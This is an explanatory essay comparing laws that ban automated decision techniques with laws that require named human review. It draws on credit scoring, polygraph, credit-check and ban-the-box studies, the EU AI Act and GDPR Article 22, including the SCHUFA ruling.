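# Named human accountability versus bans on automated decision techniques

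## What are the two approaches, and what would it mean for one to work better?

Lenders, employers and public agencies use software to score people when deciding who gets a loan, a job interview or a benefit payment. Some scores are wrong, some disadvantage one ethnic group more than another, and many people object to a machine deciding their case at all. Lawmakers have two main ways to respond. They can ban the technique, or they can allow it but require a person to have final authority and be accountable for the result.

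An automated decision is a decision about a person that software makes or effectively determines through a score or recommendation. Including scores matters because credit agencies often say they only supply a number. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) cites a ruling by the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision.

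A technique ban forbids a method or an input, no matter who makes the final decision. For example, a law against lie detectors in hiring still applies if a manager studies the polygraph chart before deciding. A sole-automation ban is narrower because it forbids a decision only when no human takes a real part in it. The best-known example is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law. Many laws add an audit duty, which requires an organisation to have a system's outcomes tested, sometimes by an outsider, and to record or publish the result. Others add an explanation duty, which requires the organisation to tell the affected person why it made its decision.

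### A refused loan

Suppose a woman applies for a loan. The lender buys a score from a credit agency and refuses anyone below 60. With an accurate file, she would score 71. But the agency matches debts to people by surname and first initial, and it has put a stranger's unpaid phone bill in her file. She scores 54, and the lender's software sends a refusal.

A similar dispute reached the CJEU in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A lender refused OQ a loan after the German credit agency SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and to erase entries she believed were false. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but withheld the elements and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its business customers made the decisions.

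A technique ban acts earliest. If the law forbids credit scores, nobody computes the score of 54, though a loan officer who reads the same file by hand will still find the stranger's phone bill in it. A ban on a single input prevents the error only if the error is in that input. German law, as the CJEU set it out, forbids lenders to use a score based exclusively on address data, but that rule would not exclude the phone bill. It also limits which unpaid debts may count. For instance, a court must have confirmed the debt, or the creditor must have sent at least two formal notices, warned the debtor about the credit agency and received no objection. These conditions don't check whether the debt is in the right person's file. The stranger may well have received two notices and ignored both, in which case the phone bill could still count.

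A sole-automation ban applies at the moment of refusal. Unless an exception applies, a lender breaks the rule if its software refuses people unaided, and it can comply by having an employee check the score before the refusal letter goes out. That employee is a case reviewer, someone who checks an individual machine output before or after it takes effect. If she opens the file and sees that the phone bill carries a different date of birth, she catches the error. But if she has forty seconds per file and no access to the underlying entries, she will confirm the score of 54. This is nominal review, meaning human sign-off that changes nothing because the person lacks the time, information, skill or authority to disagree.

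A final decision-maker has legal authority to decide the individual case, whatever the machine recommends. Canada requires one for federal decisions with high social impact (Green, 2021, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*). At the lender, such a person could grant the loan because the applicant's bank statements look sound, without finding the error. That would be an override, a human decision that departs from the machine's recommendation. But the phone bill would stay in the file, and the next lender would receive the same 54. The decision-maker might also trust the number over the statements. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output, or to overlook what it missed, despite contrary evidence.

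An accountable manager is a named senior person who answers to a regulator for a system or business area but doesn't decide each case or see individual applications. Her best chance to prevent a mistake is before launch, when she can reject a matching rule that ignores dates of birth. Her next chance to act comes months later, when complaints pile up, and a correction then helps future applicants but not the person already affected.

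The effect of an audit duty depends on what the auditor must test. An auditor who compares approval rates will miss one wrong file among thousands, but one who checks the entries in a sample of files against creditors' records could find the fault in the matching rule.

A duty to explain relies on the applicant to spot errors. If the lender has to tell her that an unpaid phone bill caused her low score, she can recognize that she never had that phone contract. But she learns this after the refusal, and it helps her only if somebody then has to correct the file. The duty must also fall on whoever holds the information. The German court that referred OQ's case to the CJEU warned of a gap in which the agency would not have to explain the score's logic to her because it had not taken the decision, and the lender could not explain it because it did not have the details.

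### Three people under one phrase

People debating these rules tend to use the phrase "human in the loop" for the case reviewer, the final decision-maker and the accountable manager alike. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, define it as an individual involved in one particular algorithmic decision, which excludes the accountable manager. *Society-in-the-Loop* (2017) applies it to anyone who would bear the consequences of a mistake, whether that person is in a tight control loop, like a drone operator, or a much slower one. Baum and Laux complain that the phrase covers both a worker who labels training examples and a manager who can override a hiring recommendation.

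Their remedy is to sort people by how they affect the decision process. Some are gates, meaning that the process produces no decision until they act, and others are switches, who can interrupt a process that runs by default. A final decision-maker is a gate. A case reviewer is a gate if every refusal needs her signature, but a switch if refusals go out unless she stops them. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) reads the European Union's AI Act as requiring, for high-risk systems, a human who is able to override the system, not just one who is present. Someone who reads weekly summaries can change only future decisions. That is close to the position of the accountable manager, which *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls "over the loop", its term for people who set objectives and review aggregate performance.

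Ideally, the person with final authority over a decision also answers for the result, but laws often separate the two. The United Kingdom's Senior Managers Regime names people who answer for parts of a financial firm, but they may never open a loan file. The employee who does open the file may be anonymous to the applicant. *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025) suggests that a company can meet the GDPR's safeguard with a phone line on which customers ask whichever person answers to reconsider an automated decision.

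The applicant may not be able to find out who that was. In the CJEU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-579/21* (2023), a customer of a Finnish bank wanted to know which employees had consulted his data. The court held that he could learn the dates and purposes of the consultations, but that the GDPR gave him no right to the employees' names unless he needed them to exercise his other rights effectively. Even then, the employees' own rights would have to be taken into account. The case concerned staff who looked up records, but the reasoning would probably also apply to staff who check a score. Levitina (2024) adds in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* that the GDPR sets no quality requirements for human involvement in a decision, so the individual has to accept whichever reviewer the company provides.

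Separating authority from answerability can also hurt the employee. Crootof and colleagues borrow the term "liability sponge" for a person who takes the blame for an outcome she had no real power to change.

### A prohibition that a human satisfies

A sole-automation ban is worded like a technique ban, but in practice it mainly requires human review. The lender in the example may keep the same score, faulty data and cut-off of 60, provided that a person takes part before the refusal goes out. The rule bans only refusals that nobody looked at. Otherwise it imposes a duty to involve a case reviewer who has some power to disagree but need not be senior or named. Levitina describes Article 22 as an individual right in form that operates as a general prohibition, which companies meet through human review.

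Green collected 41 laws, bills and guidance documents on human oversight of government algorithms and found that 20 restrict "solely" automated decisions. Another 14 stress human discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human input. Green argues that organisations can comply with a restriction on "solely" automated decisions by adding a nominal human, which gives them a reason to do so. A report that such a law "worked" therefore needs checking, because firms may have stopped refusing people automatically, or they may have hired reviewers who may or may not have changed any outcomes.

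Other laws combine a true technique ban with a human duty. The European Union's *Directive 2023/2225* (2023) on consumer credit applies from 20 November 2026. According to the European Parliament's summary, it bans two inputs from creditworthiness checks, namely special categories of data, such as health data, and social networks as an outside source. It also imposes a human duty by giving consumers a right to human intervention by the lender wherever the check involves automated processing. If wrong refusals fall in 2027, either part could be responsible.

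### Six yardsticks

Crootof and colleagues list nine reasons why a lawmaker might want a human in an automated process, including correcting errors, giving reasons, protecting dignity, having someone to hold liable, slowing the machine down and saving jobs. They note that lawmakers rarely choose among these, and that without a stated purpose nobody can tell whether adding the human succeeded. The same is true of bans. Six criteria cover most of what supporters of either approach hope for.

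The most obvious measure of which approach works better is the number of wrong decisions, which in lending means refusing people who would have repaid and approving people who will not. The next is disparate impact, a large difference in outcomes between protected groups caused by a rule that is neutral on its face. The agency's rule of matching by surname and initial could produce such a difference, since it will put more strangers' debts into the files of a group in which a few surnames are very common. A common way to measure disparate impact is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. If a lender approves 60 per cent of one group and 42 per cent of another, the second group's ratio is 0.7.

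Redress means how likely a person is to get a wrong decision reversed, and how long that takes. Green points out that review on request puts the burden on people the decision has already harmed, many of whom have neither the knowledge nor the means to ask. Compliance means whether organisations obey the rule. The GDPR's predecessor contained a provision much like Article 22, which was little used in practice, according to *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025). Cost includes staff time, delay, and the small loans that no lender will make once checking them costs more than they earn.

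Respect for the person is the hardest to measure. Crootof and colleagues distinguish two claims about it. The strong claim is that a human's presence in itself makes a decision more humane. The weaker claim is that the human matters because she can hear an objection or consider unusual circumstances. Evidence about reviewers bears on the weaker claim, but counting errors could not settle the strong one.

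An invented example shows how much results can differ between the yardsticks. There are 10,000 applicants, half from each of two groups. The score leads to 1,000 refusals in each group, so both have an approval rate of 80 per cent and the impact ratio is 1. Of the 2,000 refusals, 200 are wrong. Case reviewers then read every case and reverse 250 refusals, 100 of them wrong and 150 correct.

Wrong refusals have halved, so the reviewers have succeeded on redress. But the lender has also made 150 loans that will go bad, so mistakes among these files have risen from 200 to 250. If 230 of the reversals went to the first group and 20 to the second, the approval rates are now 84.6 and 80.4 per cent, and the impact ratio has fallen to 0.95. The reviews took 500 hours, at fifteen minutes a file.

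A ban on the score could produce yet another ranking. Loan officers would decide all 10,000 cases, which some applicants would value for its own sake. The number of mistakes would depend on how well the officers judge people without a score. The effect of any ban depends on what replaces the banned technique.

That is one reason why almost no study compares the two approaches directly. A fair test would need similar applicants under at least three arrangements: loan officers without the score, the score alone, and the score with a person making the final decision. Legislatures seldom create those conditions because they usually apply one rule to everyone from the same date. Researchers who study bans tend to compare outcomes before and after the ban, while those who study human duties test how people use a score in a laboratory or count how often office staff override it. These two kinds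 of research measure results in different units. Lenders also never learn whether the people they refused would have repaid.

Lawmakers have not asked for such evidence either. Green found that policies requiring human oversight rarely cite data showing that it works, and *Humanwashing* (2026) still says that too few people have examined what human oversight means. Compliance is also hard to observe. A company that reads the GDPR narrowly can conclude that it need not tell people about the automation if it adds a human to the process, and Levitina warns that breaches then become effectively impossible to detect.

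Michigan provides a rare comparison of error rates with and without human review. The state's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to identify benefit fraud, and for a time the software issued fraud accusations and began taking money from people's wages and tax refunds with no human involved. Crootof and colleagues report that a later audit put the error rate at 93 per cent, against 44 per cent where a human had reviewed the finding. Nobody assigned cases to the two groups at random, so the reviewed cases may have differed in other ways. The comparison also bears only on a sole-automation ban, because both groups of cases used MIDAS. A technique ban would have left the state with caseworkers and no MIDAS, and the comparison includes no error rate for that arrangement.

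## What happens when a law bans a technique?

Supporters of technique bans want some methods gone altogether, for reasons that no improvement in human review would satisfy.

A ban on a technique is easier to check than a requirement for genuine human review. If the law forbids lie detectors in hiring, an inspector only has to find out whether the employer gave anyone the test, and applicants who took it can tell him. To enforce a review requirement, he has to establish whether the reviewer actually thought about the case, and the company can produce signed forms either way.

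Human review also can't fix a method that doesn't measure what its seller claims. Suppose a lie detector gives the right answer for 80 per cent of thieves and 80 per cent of honest people, and a shop tests 1,000 employees, of whom 10 steal. The test flags 8 thieves and 198 honest people. A reviewer now has 206 charts, 96 per cent of them from innocent staff, and can't tell from the charts who is a thief. She needs other evidence, such as stock records, and if she has it, she could have started with it. The test has still raised the share of thieves among the people she reviews from 1 to 4 per cent, which helps if she investigates further, but it would be unjust to fire people on that basis. If the test is no better than a coin toss, it doesn't raise the share at all, and she has no reason to use it because following its results would make her decisions random.

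Finally, some uses may wrong people even when the prediction is accurate. The preamble to the European Union's AI Act bases its ban on certain crime predictions on the presumption of innocence, saying that the state should judge people on what they have done, not on a forecast from their personal characteristics. This objection still applies when a police officer carefully confirms the forecast. But insurers and lenders also treat people according to what similar people did, so the argument would forbid a great deal unless it were limited. Legislators have applied it only in particular settings, such as policing and the workplace, where the stakes are high or the person can't easily refuse.

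### The polygraph

The U.S. *Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988* banned most private employers from using lie detectors. Under the U.S. Code's *Prohibitions on lie detector use* (2023), an employer may not require, request or suggest a test, and may not use or ask about the results of one. The ban on requests matters because a person who needs the job can hardly refuse.

But the Act has large exemptions. Boston University's *Polygraph Protection Act*, a summary for staff, notes that federal, state and local governments are exempt, as are tests that the federal government gives to some private individuals in national security work. The U.S. Code's *Employee Polygraph Protection Act* also lists exemptions for security services, drug security and ongoing investigations. These exemptions are hard to reconcile with the argument that the polygraph is worthless, because a worthless test would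 reveal no more about a security guard's honesty than about a shop assistant's. They make more sense if Congress thought the polygraph was weakly informative and open to abuse, and tolerated it where a dishonest employee could do the most damage.

In ongoing investigations, the Act also imposes something close to a duty on the human decision-maker. The employer may ask a suspected employee to take the test, but may not dismiss her because of the results without additional supporting evidence. For most private hiring, only the ban applies.

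Employers could still legally screen for honesty with written tests, because the Act defines a lie detector as a mechanical or electrical device. These questionnaires ask, for example, how common the applicant thinks theft by staff is. They were already on sale in 1988 and were the obvious replacement. There is little documentation of how many employers switched or whether the questionnaires rejected fewer honest people. Without those figures, nobody can say whether the ban made hiring more accurate or only replaced one source of mistakes with another.

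### Article 5 of the AI Act

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act lists the AI practices it bans. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) is a marked-up copy of the Act that shows this year's amendments. Three of the original bans concern judgements about individuals, and they treat human involvement differently.

The ban on emotion recognition covers systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except those used for medical or safety reasons. It has no exemption for tools that only advise a manager. The Act's preamble bases the ban partly on scientific grounds, since people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and partly on the imbalance of power between employer and employee.

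The social scoring ban also applies whether or not a human makes the final decision, but it is less clear-cut. It covers scores that rate people over time on their social behaviour or personal characteristics, and only where the score leads to bad treatment in an unrelated context or to treatment out of proportion to the behaviour. An inspector can't determine whether treatment is disproportionate just by checking whether a scoring system is in use.

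Of the Act's bans, only the one on crime prediction has an exemption for human assessment. The Act forbids AI systems that predict, based solely on profiling or personality traits, whether a person will commit an offence. It exempts systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, provided that the assessment already rests on objective and verifiable facts linked to criminal activity. Here "solely" describes the evidence rather than the degree of automation, as it would in a sole-automation ban, so an officer's approval doesn't make a prediction lawful if it rests on a profile alone, without facts about an actual crime.

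The 2026 amendments left all three in place. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a reference page on the amending regulation, reports that the regulation expanded the list from eight practices to ten and withdrew nothing already in force. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the additions concern sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material, so they deal with generated images and have little to do with scoring people. They take effect on 2 December 2026.

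Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* explains that the new prohibition covers systems whose provider has not put reasonable and adequate safety measures in place. If two companies have similar image generators, one could therefore be banned and the other allowed because it has better filters. This makes the prohibition partly a duty of care, and harder to check than a rule against polygraphs. The Council of the EU's compilation of comments (2026) records that Finland objected during the negotiations that new prohibited practices would complicate the process and reduce predictability.

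### What an employer does without the score

An employer who loses a screening method still has to choose somebody. Economists describe the choice with a simple model, which Ballance, Clifford and Shoag, in *No More Credit Score*, take from earlier work on discrimination. The employer has a signal *s* about an applicant, such as a test result, and a belief about the average quality of the applicant's group. She estimates the applicant's quality as

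*w·s* + (1 − *w*)·(group average)

where *w* is a weight between 0 and 1. If true quality varies a lot within the group and the signal contains little random error, *w* is close to 1 and the group hardly matters. If the signal is mostly noise, *w* is close to 0 and the employer falls back on the average. Formally, *w* is the variance of true quality divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the noise.

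In this example, group A has an average quality of 60 and group B has an average of 50. In both groups, true quality has a standard deviation of 8 and the signal's error has a standard deviation of 6, so *w* is 64/(64 + 36), or 0.64. The employer hires anyone whose estimated quality is at least 58.

A woman from group B has a signal of 70. The employer's estimate for her is 0.64 × 70 + 0.36 × 50 = 62.8, and she gets the job. A man from group A has a signal of 50, so his estimate is 0.64 × 50 + 0.36 × 60 = 53.6, and he doesn't get it. If the law bans the signal, the employer estimates 60 for everyone in group A and 50 for everyone in group B, so the man gets the job instead of the woman.

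Before the ban, the employer accepted about 62 per cent of applicants from group A and 11 per cent from group B, an impact ratio of 0.17. After the ban, she accepts all of A and none of B, so the ratio falls to 0. Strong candidates from B, the group with the lower average, lose the only information that distinguished them from the rest of their group. Real employers have limited vacancies and keep other information, such as education and interviews, so actual effects should be much smaller.

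American law already forbids an employer to count an applicant's race against her. When the groups are racial, the second half of the formula describes conduct that is mostly illegal. But a manager can do it entirely in his head, and removing the signal makes it more tempting.

Bartik and Nelson (2025), in *Deleting a Signal*, showed that a ban can hurt one group even when the groups' averages are the same. The effect depends on how precise the banned signal is for that group compared with the remaining signals. Suppose groups C and D both have an average quality of 55, with a standard deviation of 8, and the employer's hiring threshold is 60. The banned signal has an error of 6 for both groups. The employer also holds interviews, whose error is 10 for group C and 16 for group D, perhaps because interviewers understand applicants like themselves better.

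Two applicants, one from each group, score 70 on both measures. Using both measures, the employer estimates 65.6 for the applicant from C and 65.0 for the one from D, and hires both. Using only the interview, she estimates 60.9 and 58, and hires only the applicant from C. The interview is noisier for group D, which hurts the group here because the job is selective. If the employer hired everyone above 50, a method that gave little information about an applicant would help the group, since an average applicant would be good enough to hire.

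A ban should do no harm when the banned method measures nothing. The correct *w* is then 0, and an employer who knew this would already ignore the method. If she wrongly believes in it, taking it away improves her decisions. The arguments from worthless methods and from substitution are therefore compatible, and which one applies depends on how much information the banned method carries.

### Credit checks in hiring

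Bans on employer credit checks are the closest thing to a test of what happens when a law bans a technique. Washington passed the first state law in 2007, and nine more states had followed by the time Ballance and colleagues wrote. Most of these laws exempt financial institutions. Supporters argued that credit reports often contain errors, that debts tend to come from illness or divorce, and that the checks exclude more Black and Hispanic applicants. The laws forbid an input and impose no duty of human review, so their effects come from the ban and from how employers adapted to it.

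Ballance and colleagues compared neighbourhoods because they couldn't link individual credit scores to jobs. They looked at census tracts where the average score was below 620, the usual subprime line. In states with a ban, employment among residents of these tracts rose by 3.7 to 7.5 per cent relative to similar tracts elsewhere. The gains were largest in government jobs and absent in finance, as one would expect given the exemptions. People in low-score tracts near a state border also became more likely to commute into a state with a ban, which is hard to explain by their home neighbourhood doing well.

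The statistical evidence is weaker than these checks suggest. When the researchers assigned imaginary bans to states that had none, 6 to 8 per cent of them had an estimated effect at least as large as the real ban's.

The jobs seem to have come from other applicants. Employment fell in tracts with average scores between 630 and 650, and total employment in the state did not rise. The researchers also studied 74 million online job advertisements and found that employers raised other requirements. In cities with low scores, the share of advertisements requiring a college degree rose by about 5 percentage points, and the average experience required rose by about three months. Black workers' unemployment rose by about 1 percentage point relative to that of other workers in the same state. Ballance and colleagues point out that in neighbourhoods with more Black residents, college degrees are scarcer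 relative to decent credit scores, so a switch from credit reports to degrees works against those residents.

Bartik and Nelson found a larger racial effect. The bans reduced Black job-seekers' job-finding rate by 3 percentage points and raised involuntary separations among newly hired Black workers by 4 points. They attribute this mainly to the remaining screening tools, such as interviews, whose errors have a standard deviation about 60 per cent larger for Black applicants than for white ones. The rise in separations supports that explanation, because employers with worse information more often hire people unsuited to the job and find out later.

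The bans seem to have helped the people they most directly target. *Who Benefits from Bans on Employer Credit Checks?* (Friedberg, Hynes and Pattison, 2021) found that the bans raised the rate of finding a job by about 28 per cent among unemployed people who reported in a national survey that their household had recently failed to meet essential expenses. For a typical spell of unemployment, this means starting work seven weeks earlier and earning an extra $3,700. The improvement appeared only among people looking for work in occupations the bans covered. They also stayed in their new jobs longer, which is evidence against the worry that employers were hiring blindly.

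These findings conflict less than they appear to. Someone behind on her bills gains when employers can't check her credit, while a Black applicant with a good credit report loses a way to prove herself, and both can happen under one law. Friedberg and colleagues had too few Black job-seekers in the ban states to measure the racial effect well. When they restricted their sample to match the survey that Bartik and Nelson used, their estimate moved towards the negative result. They also couldn't rule out small losses among the many job-seekers without money trouble that would together cancel the gain.

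Employers may also have advertised fewer jobs. *The Unintended Consequences of Employer Credit Check Bans for Labor Markets* (Cortés, Glover and Tasci, 2022) compares occupations that the laws cover with exempt ones, and the working-paper version estimates that vacancies fell by 5.5 per cent. As the substitution model predicts, vacancies fell more in counties with many subprime borrowers and less in occupations where employers could rely on other common signals.

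It's unclear how far employers complied. Records from Equifax, one of the three large American credit bureaus, show that employers' credit checks fell by only 7 to 11 per cent. Ballance and colleagues call this somewhat surprising and suggest that exempt industries and poor data from a single bureau may explain part of it. But the small drop weakens the claim that bans are easy to enforce. Applicants may not know whether a credit report led to their rejection, whereas they would know if they had taken a polygraph test.

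### Criminal records

"Ban-the-box" laws, named for the box that applicants tick if they have a criminal record, forbid employers from asking about records early in hiring. Most allow a background check later, so the ban is temporary and weaker than a ban on credit reports. About half of the 222 state and local laws also follow federal guidance on when a record justifies rejecting someone, which adds some duty to assess the person. Any effect on employers' first responses must come from hiding the record, because the assessment happens later.

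Agan and Starr (2018), in *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination*, measured those first responses. They sent about 15,000 online applications from fictitious young men to employers in New Jersey and New York City, before and after the laws took effect. They varied whether the applicant had a distinctly Black or white name and whether he had a felony conviction. Before the laws, employers who asked about criminal records were 63 per cent more likely to call back an applicant with no record. White applicants to those employers received 7 per cent more callbacks than similar Black applicants before the laws, and 43 per cent more after the employers removed the question. The impact ratio therefore fell from about 0.93 to 0.70.

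Agan and Starr think the employers relied on an exaggerated idea of the difference in conviction rates between Black and white men. If so, the harm is greater than in the model above, where the employer knows the true averages. White men with convictions gained most, because employers seemed to assume that white applicants had none.

The experiment is the best evidence of substitution, since the researchers controlled everything in the applications. But the applicants were fictitious, so the experiment couldn't measure employment, and the laws' effect on employment is much less certain. *The unintended consequences of “ban the box”* (Doleac and Hansen, 2018) uses a monthly government survey to compare places that adopted the laws at different times between 2004 and 2014. Among men aged 25 to 34 without a college degree, employment fell by 3.4 percentage points for Black men and 2.3 points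 for Hispanic men, though the estimate for Hispanic men is less certain. Employment rose among older Black men without degrees, which fits the idea that employers were avoiding those they thought most likely to have been in prison recently.

Later researchers have cast doubt on the size of this effect. In *Revisiting the Unintended Consequences of Ban the Box*, Burton and Wasser (2025) corrected errors in the list of laws and found that the result barely changed in the survey Doleac and Hansen used. But they found no effect in a second government survey with a much larger sample, and differences in who was in the samples did not seem to explain why the results differed.

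Kaestner and Wang (2024), in *Ban-the-Box Laws*, extended the analysis to 2019, by which time many more laws covered private employers. They reproduced the fall in young Black men's employment up to 2014, but found a small rise afterwards and no statistically significant effect over the whole period. They also found that the earlier fall came mostly from laws that applied only to state government jobs. These laws seemed to reduce young Black men's employment by about 10 percentage points, although only around 2 per cent of the sample worked in such jobs. So large an effect through so few jobs is implausible, even if some private employers copied the state.

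Of seven studies that Kaestner and Wang count, including their own, two found benefits, three found no effect and two found harm. Shoag and Veuger (2016), in *Banning the Box*, found that employment rose by up to 4 per cent in high-crime neighbourhoods and that Black men gained on balance, even though employers began asking for more experience. Kaestner and Wang consider a gain of this size implausible too, because few residents of those neighbourhoods have criminal records. Rose, in *Does Banning the Box Help Ex-Offenders Get Jobs?*, used individuals' conviction and employment records and found that a 2013 Seattle law made almost no difference to people with convictions. Employers may have run the check after the interview instead.

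Weak enforcement could explain some of the null results. Kaestner and Wang report that 21 per cent of businesses in Minneapolis–St Paul still had the forbidden question on their forms in 2016. Anyone can see this violation by reading the form, so even a clear rule evidently needs somebody to enforce it.

### From banned inputs to banned algorithms

Credit reports and criminal records are inputs, and none of these laws removed an algorithm. That difference affects what one can conclude from these laws about banning a technique.

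A law that bans a credit-scoring formula but lets loan officers read the same files changes only how the information is combined, so the substitution model is of little use in that case. A law that bans one input but leaves the algorithm in place is more like the credit-check laws, though substitution could be more thorough. An employer who loses credit reports has to think of asking for a degree instead, whereas software retrained without the banned input will automatically put more weight on anything correlated with it.

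Studies of employers that added a screening method suggest what could happen when a law bans a method rather than the use of a fact about the applicant. Doleac and Hansen describe a study by Autor and Scarborough of a national firm that introduced personality tests. Minority applicants tended to score lower, so many people expected the firm to hire fewer of them. The racial mix of its staff did not change, and the people it hired were more productive. Wozniak found that drug testing raised Black employment by 7 to 30 per cent, most of all among low-skilled Black men, because applicants who didn't use drugs could now prove it. In both cases, a ban justified by average scores would have removed a useful method. But these methods measured something real, so the results don't justify using software that supposedly reads honesty or enthusiasm from a face.

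A ban's effect also depends on what information it hides. Ballance and colleagues mention Goldin and Rouse's finding that orchestras hired more women when auditions concealed the player's sex, so that the jury had to judge the playing. Credit-check bans instead hide applicants' credit history and leave group membership visible. A legislator who wants the orchestras' result needs to conceal group membership from whoever decides, which is possible behind a screen but difficult in an interview.

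### A ban on correcting scores

One American law bans a statistical correction. In the 1980s the U.S. Employment Service, which referred job-seekers to employers, reported aptitude test scores as percentiles within the applicant's own racial group. Suppose one group averages 60 on a test and another averages 50, both with a standard deviation of 10. An applicant who scores 68 in the first group and one who scores 58 in the second are both at about the 79th percentile, so the employer would see the same number for each.

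Supporters of adjusting test scores by race argue that tests predict job performance imperfectly. If two groups differ by one standard deviation on the test but by a third of a standard deviation in job performance, a single cut-off rejects many people from the lower-scoring group who would have done well. A National Research Council committee defended score adjustments on roughly these grounds in 1989. Opponents replied that the practice gave people with different results the same score because of their race, and that it could mislead employers about what the score meant.

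In the Civil Rights Act of 1991, Congress barred employers from adjusting scores, using different cut-offs or otherwise altering the results of employment-related tests on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The ban applies whoever makes the final decision and creates no duty for a human reviewer.

The ban's effect on hiring is difficult to establish. Critics expected employers who kept the tests to hire fewer Black and Hispanic applicants. Employers could also have dropped the tests, lowered the cut-off for everyone, or treated scores within the margin of error as equal. Researchers can compare states with and without bans on credit checks, but they can't do the same here because this ban took effect nationwide.

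Lawyers also disagree about what the ban means for hiring software. On a narrow reading, it covers only changes to an applicant's result, so a developer may still compare several models before anyone applies and choose the one with the smallest racial gap. On a broader reading, choosing a model for that reason also alters results on the basis of race, so the ban would rule out some of the most direct ways to reduce disparate impact.

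The ban also applies when an employer uses the formula above to lower a Black applicant's test score towards the average for the applicant's racial group, because this adjusts the score by race. An investigator can find the adjustment if it is in software, but is much less likely to prove that a hiring manager made it in his head.

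## How does European data protection law limit decisions made solely by machine?

The GDPR leaves most scoring techniques legal. Article 22 bans decisions made solely by machine, but it has exceptions, and under most of them the company must involve a human afterwards if the person asks.

### From the French act to the GDPR

European limits on decisions made solely by machine began in France. In 1974 *Le Monde* revealed a government plan to link citizens' files across departments through a single identity number, and the outcry led to the data protection act of 1978. Article 2 of the act barred courts from using a software-generated personality profile to judge a person's behaviour. Public agencies and private companies could use such a profile, but not as the only basis for a decision.

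The act banned judges from using an automated technique at all, and banned everyone else from basing decisions solely on automation. Article 3 added an early form of the duty to explain, by letting people find out and dispute the information and reasoning behind an automated result used against them.

The European data protection directive of 1995 adopted only the weaker of the two bans. When the European Commission explained an earlier draft, it worried that decision-makers would give a computer's output too much weight because it looked objective. This problem, called automation bias, arises when a human takes part in the decision. Yet Article 15 of the directive covered only decisions based solely on automated processing. The processing also had to evaluate personal qualities, such as reliability or performance at work, so the rule did not cover a cash machine that refused a withdrawal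 from an empty account.

Until the GDPR replaced the directive in May 2018, national laws implemented Article 15 differently. Germany prohibited decisions made solely by automated means, with exceptions. The United Kingdom let people opt out of such decisions by sending a company written notice.

### How Article 22 works

Verfassungsblog (2023) sets out three conditions for Article 22 of the GDPR to apply. There must be a decision about an individual, it must be based solely on automated processing, and it must have legal effects or affect the person in a similarly significant way. Cutting off a benefit has a legal effect. The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a similarly significant effect. The article still applies if an employee merely forwards the result.

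The significance condition is hardest to apply when software makes many small decisions about the same person. *Another View on Article 22 GDPR* (Mike, 2026) distinguishes losing a single transaction from a change in someone's standing. A courier is not significantly affected when the software offers one delivery to somebody closer, but he is if it marks him as unreliable and moves him down the queue for future deliveries. Mike also argues that a series of automated steps can together trigger Article 22 even if no single step would. This doctrine is his own, and regulators may not adopt it.

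If all three conditions hold, the company needs one of three exceptions:

- The decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person.
- A European or national law authorises the decision and lays down safeguards.
- The person has given explicit consent.

The rule is stricter for sensitive data, such as health records. A company may automate a decision based on such data only with the person's explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, and it must protect the person's interests in either case.

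Under Article 22 of the GDPR, a company that relies on a contract or on consent to make a decision solely by machine must let the person obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. This means that someone must review the case if she asks. If the company relies on an authorising law, that law must supply the safeguards. Other articles of the GDPR require the company to tell people that it automates such decisions and to give them meaningful information about the logic involved.

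The lender that automatically refused the woman with a score of 54 would probably rely on the contract exception. That exception applies only if automation is *necessary* for the contract, which is debatable for loans, since banks made them for centuries without it. In joint guidelines from 2017, European data protection authorities interpreted necessity narrowly and said that a company should use a less intrusive method if one would work. But they accepted that an employer with tens of thousands of applications might need software to sift them. A lender with thirty thousand applications a day therefore has a stronger case than one with thirty, which makes the ban easiest to avoid for the companies that make the most automated decisions.

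### Right or prohibition

Article 22 is worded as a right "not to be subject to" an automated decision. Lawyers disagreed for years about whether a person had to invoke that right for it to apply. Suppose a lender has no valid exception, its software refuses loans to 5,000 people, and 50 of them object. If Article 22 is a right to object, the lender has to reconsider 50 cases. If it is a prohibition, all 5,000 refusals were unlawful from the start.

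The wording favours the first reading, as does the article's place in the chapter on individual rights. The EU's 2016 directive on police data explicitly requires governments to prohibit such decisions, which suggests that legislators would have written an explicit prohibition here too if they had intended one. Tosoni was among the minority of scholars who favoured the first reading.

The exceptions provide the best textual argument for the other side, since a company would hardly need explicit consent if it could go ahead whenever nobody objected. Mike adds that, in practice, people would first have to learn that software had decided about them and then know to object, which is hardest for those least equipped to do it.

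In *OQ v Land Hessen*, the SCHUFA case, the CJEU treated Article 22 as a prohibition in principle that nobody has to invoke, as Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* explains. A company now has to show that an exception applies, and a regulator can act without waiting for a complaint from someone refused by an automated decision.

### Why the score was the decision

SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a score, and German case law supported that defence. In 2014 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, had held that a score was not an automated decision if it merely prepared a decision that a human still had to make.

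The CJEU interpreted "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a probability about someone. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA did this automatically. To assess the effect on the applicant, the court relied on the German court's description of how banks behaved. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the key finding that a poor score led to refusal "in almost all cases". If refusal nearly always follows a poor score, producing the score already has a significant effect on the applicant.

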